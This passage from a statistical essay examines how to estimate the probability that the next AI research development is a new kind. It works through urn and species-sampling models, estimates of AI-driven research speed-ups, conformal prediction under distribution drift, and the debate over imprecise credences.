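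It is less clear that one novelty caused the next. For three Last.fm listeners, the bunching was especially strong for artists with about ten songs played. The researchers suggest this may reflect people listening to whole albums. They could see only what people did, not the possibilities each novelty opened up, so they call their measures indirect.

The basic urn doesn't reproduce this bunching, so the researchers added a version in which colours can have related meanings. Each batch of new colours shares a label. A ball has weight 1 if it shares a label with the last one drawn, if it triggered that label's batch, or if the last draw triggered it. Every other ball has weight η, which is at most 1. When η is below 1, the next draw depends on the last one, so the order of past draws affects predictions as well as the probability of the whole record.

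With η = 0.3, ν = 10 and ρ = 8, the simulated records showed the same kind of bunching as the real ones. The basic urn with this ν and ρ would produce new kinds at a constant long-run rate, but here the number of kinds grew only as about n^0.375. Staying close to the current topic made new kinds arrive in bursts and made them rarer overall. A burst of related AI discoveries can therefore occur while the long-run rate of novelty is falling.

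### Models in which order matters but trends do not

Some models drop exchangeability but still rule out predictable trends, as exchangeability does, because their sequences are conditionally identically distributed (given the past, every future observation has the same distribution). Berti and colleagues point out that a prediction rule satisfying this condition is much easier to write down than one that yields an exchangeable sequence.

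The urn with triggering fails the condition. With N₀ = 2, ρ = 2 and ν = 1, if we know only that the first draw is A, the second is A with probability 0.5 and the third is A with probability 0.4625, so a forecaster can expect A's probability to fall. In the exchangeable version, both probabilities are 0.25.

Airoldi, Costa and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized species sampling priors with latent Beta reinforcements*, construct species models that satisfy the condition without being exchangeable in general. Every observation i has a hidden random weight Wᵢ between 0 and 1. The next observation copies the latest one with probability 1 − Wₙ. Otherwise it moves back one place and copies that observation with probability 1 − Wₙ₋₁, and so on. If it passes all n without copying any, it is a new kind, which happens with probability

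$$r_n=W_1W_2\cdots W_n.$$

Given the weights, this product can never rise, even right after a new kind appears. An observer who can't see the weights learns about them from the record, but she can't expect novelty to increase.

The distribution of the weights controls how quickly the chance of copying an earlier observation falls with its age. If each weight has a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, its average is 0.9. Before any data arrive, the next observation has a 10% chance of copying the latest one and a 3.5% chance of copying the one ten places before that. The expected number of kinds is 9.6 after 30 observations, close to the ten in the invented record, but rises only to 10 in an endless sequence.

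Under a second choice, the average weight approaches 1 as the record grows. Before any data are seen, its novelty probability is θ/(θ + n), the same as under the De Morgan–Ewens rule, so the expected number of kinds is also the same. But in the long run the number of kinds divided by log n converges to a random value instead of to θ, so two histories with the same θ can have very different numbers of kinds.

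Airoldi and colleagues applied their model to chromosome measurements from breast cancers, where neighbouring positions tend to be alike. The model suits such data because it has local dependence and no overall direction. It would also suit research in which people tend to continue what they worked on last.

### When a new kind changes the odds of the old ones

Discoveries can also change the relative odds of the existing kinds. The standard rules mostly exclude this through a property that economists call "reverse Bayesianism", which means that someone who becomes aware of a new possibility keeps the relative odds of the old ones. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that the De Morgan–Ewens and Pitman rules both have this property.

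In the invented record, kind A has appeared eight times and kind B six times. Under Pitman's rule with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, their probabilities are 7.5/31 and 5.5/31. If the next observation is of a new kind, they become 7.5/32 and 5.5/32. Both fall slightly, but A remains 1.36 times as likely as B.

Schipper also shows that exchangeability alone does not require this. For example, suppose a forecaster is unsure which exchangeable rule to use and initially gives equal weight to De Morgan–Ewens with θ = 5 and to this version of Pitman's rule. After the 30 observations, she considers A 8.7 times as likely as a given singleton. Seeing a new kind would shift her towards Pitman's rule, which gives singletons less weight, and the odds would rise to 9.0. Her beliefs are still exchangeable because they are an average of two exchangeable models.

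A paradigm shift could move the odds much further, because a new kind of discovery can replace an old one. Suppose A stands for improvements to a training method and B for new uses of existing models. A discovery that makes the method obsolete should sharply reduce the chance of another A but might make another B more likely. Pitman's rule treats the new kind only as an addition to the list, so it would keep A ahead of B until enough Bs had arrived to reverse the counts.

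Under the same rules, seeing another example of one known kind, A, doesn't change the odds between a different known kind, B, and something new. This is reasonable when sampling beetles, but routine work on one AI method might be gradually making a breakthrough more likely. To represent that, a forecaster has to specify which kinds lead to which others, and the counts don't contain that information.

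### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Feedback may be especially strong in AI research because its products can do the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and asks how much AI must be speeding up the company's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

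First, capability depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to account for the whole acceleration. Software progress must then be about 3 times as fast as before if software normally supplies half of the growth in effective compute, or about 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

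Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

$$\text{software progress}\propto\text{labour}^{0.5}\times\text{experiment compute}^{0.5}.$$

If compute stays on its old path, doubling or tripling software progress takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Third, ideas become harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up after several months of this, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. She compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside, which is more useful than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

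The first two steps are very sensitive to their inputs. The table leaves out the third step and assumes that software normally supplies half of the growth.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up of software progress | Labour needed, exponent 0.5 | Labour needed, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 times | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times | 7.4 times |
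| 3 | 5 | 25 times | 19 times |

The same reasoning supports a labour speed-up of about 2.5 to 25 across METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The agreement with the staff's own estimate is encouraging, but people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

The assumption about experiment compute may matter even more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have a strong incentive to give them more compute. He calculates that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. The exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, so if experiment compute also tripled relative to its old path, tripling software progress would require 3 times as much labour instead of Cotra's 9.

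### Compounding against harder ideas

After a one-time speed-up, progress could be steady or keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the other two slightly stronger. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He concludes that the evidence on whether progress will keep accelerating "could still go either way".

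Lifland and colleagues are more confident, forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Extending the recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation, gives July or September. Their full model, which includes that speed-up, has a median of February, partly because it also assumes that today's systems are already better at choosing research directions. The speed-up therefore has only a modest effect on the date of that milestone but a large effect on what happens afterward.

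Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each advance speeds up research and how much harder the next advance is. Suppose each doubling of capability multiplies the speed of research by a and the effort needed for the next doubling by b. Each doubling then takes b/a times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if a is greater than b and slows if a is smaller.

The consequences for novelty depend on the unit. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and 100 attempts and produces ten new kinds. Each later doubling also produces ten new kinds but takes 1.5 times as many attempts as the one before.

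| Doubling | Attempts needed | New kinds per attempt | New kinds per year if research speed doubles each time | New kinds per year if it rises by 20% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 150 | 6.7% | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Third | 225 | 4.4% | 17.8 | 6.4 |
| Fourth | 338 | 3.0% | 23.7 | 5.1 |

Compounding determines whether new kinds arrive faster or slower in calendar time, but the probability that an attempt finds a new kind falls in the same way in both cases. Cotra's own figures fit this pattern. If labour is ten times as productive but progress is only twice as fast, each unit of research labour yields a fifth as much progress as before. A forecaster who believes in an intelligence explosion could use a model in which novelty per attempt declines without contradicting herself, as long as she also predicts that the number of attempts will rise very rapidly.

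Novelty per attempt would rise in this example only if each doubling produced more than 1.5 times as many new kinds as the last. That could happen if general improvements opened up whole fields, or if AI became much better at choosing which ideas to try. Even then, the rise would have to end, because a probability can't exceed 1.

Companies could measure some of these quantities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time, how they divide their compute, and the share of their research budget spent on capital. These figures would replace several of the assumptions about labour and compute in Cotra's calculation.

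## What can be bounded without exchangeability

Every model so far replaces exchangeability with another assumption about how developments arise. A forecaster who trusts none of these models can't bound the novelty probability from the record alone, but can bound it by adding an assumption about how fast things change.

### Two processes that fit the same record

Two different processes could each be certain to produce the invented record's 30 observations in their observed order. The first always produces a new kind next, while the second always produces an A, which is already in the record. Both give the record a probability of 1, so no analysis of it can favour either process, yet the probability that the next observation is new is 1 under the first and 0 under the second. An interval that must contain the novelty probability whatever the process therefore has to run from 0 to 1. A longer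 record doesn't help, because the same construction works for any finite number of observations.

Developments could follow one distribution up to observation 30 and a different one afterwards, perhaps because a new training method came into use. This is more plausible than AI research following a script, but it causes the same problem. Change-point models give such a wide interval for the same reason when the next regime is unknown. To narrow the interval, the forecaster has to assume some limit on change that can't be inferred from the record.

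One kind of guarantee holds for every sequence, but it concerns long-run averages. Conformal prediction methods output a set of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) widens its next set after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. With a 90% target, it misses 10% of the time in the long run, whatever process generates the data. With a step size of 0.05, the share of misses after T forecasts can differ from 10% by up to 19/T. This limit is 0.63 after 30 forecasts and 0.05 after 380.

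The guarantee holds partly because the method sometimes outputs a set that contains every outcome. For example, the prediction that the next development will be either new or old is always correct but uninformative.

### Swapping two observations

A guarantee for the next observation needs some measure of how far the data are from exchangeable. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) measure this departure by swapping the next observation with a past one.

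Suppose a model predicts a number, and the sizes of its last 30 errors are known. Standard conformal prediction takes the 28th smallest error and extends the next prediction by that amount in both directions. If the 30 errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to have any rank among the 31, so the interval contains the true value with probability at least 28/31, or about 90%.

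Now let Z be the whole sequence, including the next observation, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with observation i and the next one swapped. The total variation distance between Z and Zⁱ is the most that the swap can change the probability of any event, and under exchangeability it is zero. The forecaster also gives each past observation a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent ones, and ranks the errors using these weights. The probability of covering the true value then falls short of the target by at most

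$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{TV}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

An observation that differs greatly from the next one does little harm if its weight is small. But setting every weight to zero makes the guarantee useless, because the prediction set then contains every possible value.

Small swap distances are a much weaker requirement than near-exchangeability of the whole sequence. Barber and colleagues consider outcomes whose probability alternates between slightly below and slightly above one-half. With probabilities of 49% and 51%, coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points however long the sequence is, even though a long enough sequence is easy to tell apart from any exchangeable one.

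For independent observations, the swap distance depends only on the two distributions, and is at most 2d − d² if they are a distance d apart. Suppose the weights shrink by a factor ρ with each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most ε per observation, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If the distribution instead changed abruptly k observations ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, this bound is 35% after 10 observations and 4% after 30.

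Barber and colleagues tested the method with a target of 90%. They simulated sequences of 2,000 observations in which the relationship between the predictors and the outcome stayed fixed, changed abruptly twice or drifted steadily. They also predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states and the change in the Democratic vote in US counties between 2016 and 2020. For the election, they used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the other 1,957.

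| Data | Standard method | Weighted errors | Weighted errors and weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulation, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation, steady drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Election | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

Weighting recovered most of the lost coverage in the simulations and the electricity data, and it did no harm when the data were exchangeable. In the election data, where the weights reflected demographic similarity, coverage still fell six to eight percentage points short. Barber and colleagues add that if the next observation comes from a distribution unlike anything in the record, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

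In the simulations and the electricity data, the weights fell by 1% for each step back in time. In a record of 30 observations, the oldest would still have 74% of full weight, so this weighting would hardly differ from pooling, which weights all 30 equally.

### Other distances and data-driven weights

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) puts this method and several others into one framework. The forecaster imagines seeing all the observations without their order and assigns each one a probability of having come last. Exchangeability makes these probabilities equal. Other methods use different probabilities, and the loss of coverage from getting them wrong is again at most a total variation distance.

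*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which generally gives a tighter bound. The bound is no tighter for a yes-or-no outcome such as novelty, because both distances then equal the difference between the two probabilities.

Dependence between neighbouring observations is harder to handle. If each observation resembles the one before it, swapping two observations puts both in the wrong surroundings, so the swap distance can be large even though nothing is changing over time. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) avoids this by deleting a block of observations and comparing rearrangements of the rest. In its main example, the loss of coverage is roughly proportional to the range of the dependence divided by the length of the record. An earlier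 result gave the square root of such a ratio. For a range of 4 and a record of 100, the newer result gives 0.04 and the earlier one 0.2, ignoring constants.

A forecaster might also want to learn the weights from the data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) does this using new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that the distances in the bound then depend on the weights and can't be computed from a single stream. There is only one history of AI, so a forecaster has to fix the weights and the drift limit by judgement.

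### A drift bound for novelty

The same swap gives a bound on the novelty probability. Number the past observations 1 to 30 and the next one 31, and let Sᵢ be the event that observation i is a singleton among all 31. The next observation is new exactly when S₃₁ occurs.

Now swap observations 31 and i. The observation that was last moves to place i, and the counts stay the same. After the swap, place i therefore holds a singleton with probability P(S₃₁), whereas before the swap it did so with probability P(Sᵢ). These two probabilities can't differ by more than the swap distance, so averaging over the last ten observations gives

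$$\left|P(X_{31}\text{ is new})-\frac1{10}\sum_{i=21}^{30}P(S_i)\right|\le\frac1{10}\sum_{i=21}^{30}d_{TV}(Z,Z^i).$$

If none of these ten swaps changes the probability of any event by more than 0.05, the novelty probability is within 0.05 of the average probability of being a singleton across the last ten observations. If the swaps change no probabilities, the argument reduces to the singleton identity behind the Good–Turing estimate. The argument doesn't require independence or a model of regimes, and swaps with the first 20 observations can change probabilities by any amount.

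In the ordered invented record, four of the last ten observations are singletons, so the estimate is about 0.4, compared with the pooled estimate of 0.133. Treating the last ten as an exchangeable group gave the same figure, but this estimate allows for some change within the group and after it.

As with the ordinary Good–Turing estimate, the count comes from 30 observations instead of 31, and the next observation could repeat one of the four singletons. The novelty probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.4, even with an expected count of exactly four and no drift.

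A limit of 0.05 also allows only small changes in probability. For independent observations, it always holds if no event's probability differs by more than 2.5 percentage points between the next observation and any of the last ten, and it fails if any such difference exceeds 5 points. If robotics grew from 5% to 12% of all developments over those ten observations, the forecaster would need a higher limit.

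*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops a related idea for prediction sets. Existing methods can list only kinds already seen, so if half of new observations are of new kinds, a nominal 90% set covers at most 50%. The paper adds a "joker" that stands for every unseen kind. The basic version drops the joker only if (singletons + 1)/(n + 1) is no larger than the error rate allowed for this step. For the invented record, this ratio is 5/31, or 0.16, so a forecaster who wants 90% coverage has to keep the joker.

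Their guarantee assumes exchangeability, and they leave relaxing it to future work. The swapping argument gives a version for the last ten observations that allows for drift. The ratio becomes 5/11, and drift adds at most 0.5/11 to the error rate, so the forecaster could leave "something new" off her list only if she accepted an error rate of up to 0.5.

### The error from having only ten observations

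The drift allowance of 0.05 covers only change. The average chance of being a singleton is unknown, and four singletons in ten observations are weak evidence about it. If the ten observations were independent trials with the same chance, a 95% confidence interval would run from 0.12 to 0.74. Adding the drift allowance widens the interval to 0.07–0.79. This is only a rough guide, because whether one observation is a singleton depends on the others, but sampling error is clearly a larger problem than drift.

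Using more of the record reduces sampling error but adds older observations, which resemble the next one less. Suppose the swap distance grows by 0.01 with each step into the past.

| Observations used | Singletons among them | Estimate | Drift allowance | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Last 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| Last 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.09 |
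| All 30 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.155 | 0.06 |

If we add the drift allowance to two standard errors, the full record has the smallest total error, about 0.28. If the swap distance grew by 0.03 per step instead, the last ten observations would have the smallest total, about 0.48.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) addresses the same trade-off in estimating the frequencies of all k kinds. If the distribution moves by Δ per observation, the best number of recent observations to use is about (k/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is about (kΔ)^(1/3), ignoring constants. For ten kinds and Δ = 0.01, the best number is about 46, which is more than the invented record contains, and the error is about 0.46.

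In practice, nobody knows Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) avoids the need to know it by comparing estimates from the latest r and the latest 2r observations. In the invented record, the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 as the window doubles from 5 to 10 to 20. Each drop is at most about 1.3 standard errors of the shorter window's estimate, so the comparison gives little reason to stop at a window of 10. The order was extremely unusual under the permutation test, but that test used the first appearances of all ten kinds. Comparing past windows also can't detect a change that begins with observation 31.

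Whatever the sample size, the bound applies to the average chance of novelty across all the records that might have arisen, not the chance after this particular record. De Morgan–Ewens with θ = 5 gives the pattern of the invented record a probability of about 10⁻²³. A process could follow that model except after this one pattern, when it always produced a new kind, and no swap distance would exceed 2 × 10⁻²³. So novelty at observation 31 could be certain even under an extremely tight drift limit. To apply the estimate of 0.4 to the next development, the forecaster also has to judge that the actual record isn't such an exception.

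### Good–Turing when neighbours resemble each other

Some records show strong dependence between neighbouring observations but no long-run change. For Markov chains of this type, *Just Wing It* corrects the bias in the Good–Turing estimate with a "windowed" version. This version leaves out each observation in turn, along with its neighbours up to τ − 1 places away on each side, so a rare kind that appeared several times in a row still counts as rare. With τ = 1, it is the ordinary estimate.

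For the invented record, the estimate stays at 0.133 up to τ = 4. It rises to 0.2 at τ = 5, because the two Fs are four places apart, and to 0.27 at τ = 8. The right τ depends on the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before its state barely depends on where it started. With a suitable τ, the average squared error is at most about the mixing time divided by n, up to a logarithmic factor, and no estimator can do much better in the worst case. By this measure, 30 observations with a mixing time of 5 are equivalent to about six independent ones.

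In simulations of a chain that kept its current state about half the time, the windowed estimate had a constant bias with a window of 4, but with a window of 8 its error shrank as the record grew. On the text of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the ordinary estimate did about as well as the windowed ones. But *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* reports that Good–Turing misjudged the probability of unseen word sequences in a test on a million words, and suggests that dependence between successive sequences was the cause.

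*Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) extends the windowed estimate to a wider class of stationary processes whose dependence fades exponentially. It also estimates the total probability of kinds seen once, twice and so on. The error bound for the full set of estimates shrinks with n^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many observations.

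These methods estimate the chance that an independent draw from the long-run distribution would be new, which can differ greatly from the chance that the next observation will be new. If a chain repeats its last state 90% of the time and otherwise draws independently from that distribution, the next observation is only a tenth as likely to be new as an independent draw. The methods also assume stationarity, so they can't account for an expected rise in novelty.

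### What Good–Turing measures under drift

Suppose instead that the observations are independent but their distribution changes over time. The expected value of the Good–Turing estimate is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\text{ differs in kind from the other } n-1 \text{ observations}).$$

Because the observations are independent, each term is the chance that a fresh draw from the distribution at date i would differ from everything seen on the other dates. The estimate is therefore for the chance of seeing something new if a randomly chosen past date were rerun. As a forecast, it will tend to be too low if new kinds are becoming more common and too high if research is becoming more routine.

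*Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg 2023) likewise takes the average of the past distributions as the target. Learning this average from one draw per date takes about as many draws as learning a fixed distribution, but some questions become much harder. Testing whether the average distribution over k kinds is uniform requires a number of draws proportional to k with one draw per date, but proportional to √k with several draws per date. For 10,000 kinds, that is roughly 10,000 draws versus 100. A compiler of AI developments may therefore learn more from several observations per month than from the same number spread over more months.

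### Three ways to state the result

A forecaster who has done all this can describe the recent past, give an interval that depends on a drift limit, or state a single probability.

| Statement about the invented record | What it relies on | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| "Four of the last ten observations were of kinds that appear nowhere else in the record." | The choice of unit and categories | Any claim about the next observation |
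| "If swapping the next observation with any of the last ten changes no probability by more than 0.05, the chance of a new kind is roughly 0.07 to 0.79." | The drift limit, a rough allowance for sampling error and the judgement that this record is no exception | How likely the drift limit is to hold |
| "I think the chance of a new kind is 0.42." | The forecaster's judgement | How much evidence supports the number |

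The description is the safest statement, but many readers will treat it as a forecast. The interval lets people who disagree about drift see how much their disagreement matters. Someone who thinks 0.2 is a more realistic limit can widen the interval to run from 0 to 0.94.

The 0.42 is a weighted average. It gives 80% credence (degree of belief) to the recent pattern continuing, with novelty at 0.4, and 20% to it not continuing, with novelty guessed at 0.5. Other people could reasonably choose different numbers, so the forecaster should publish these inputs with the result. A credence can also reflect evidence that isn't in the counts, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic.

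The most useful form depends on the decision. Suppose preparing for a new kind of development costs 1 unit, and being unprepared for one costs 20. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a new kind exceeds 0.05, as every value in the interval does. If being unprepared costs only 5, the threshold rises to 0.2, which lies inside the interval, so the single credence is needed to decide whether to prepare.

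### Whether a range can be a belief

Some philosophers and statisticians hold that a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, can itself be a rational state of belief. The evidence in the invented record hardly favours 0.42 over 0.35 or 0.5, so giving a single figure seems to express more confidence than anyone has. A single figure also doesn't distinguish an estimate of 0.4 based on ten observations from the 0.4 chance of winning a lottery in which four in ten tickets win.

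Defenders of precise credences can answer that the two people would react differently to new evidence. If the next development were new, the estimate from the recent observations would rise from 4/10 to 5/11, while the chance of winning the lottery would stay at 0.4. This answers the objection for the forecaster's own beliefs, but a reader who sees only the published 0.4 still can't tell how easily new evidence would change it.

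The no-bound argument creates a serious difficulty for imprecise credences. Someone who wanted to assume nothing would admit every possible process, so her range would start at 0 to 1. After any record, it would still include a process that continues with a new kind and one that continues with an old kind, so the range would stay at 0 to 1 and she would never learn anything. To learn, she has to rule some processes out, and her choice of which ones is as subjective as a precise credence. The drift limit of 0.05, for example, is an exact number that the data don't support.

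Ranges are also hard to score. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who always answered "0 to 1" would therefore pass every time, and ten forecasts of 0.07 to 0.79 would pass if anywhere from one to seven of the observations were new.

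*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) recounts a 2012 proof that any scoring rule for range forecasts must either weaken the incentive to report honestly or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. It also describes the philosopher Jason Konek's response that the lack of a perfect rule may be part of what imprecision is. Konek has proposed a family of rules that differ in how much weight they give to the best and worst cases. Anyone who uses one must still choose an exact number for that weight.

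These objections seem to me stronger against holding a range as a belief than against reporting one. A forecaster who has to act, or who wants others to score her, needs a single probability.
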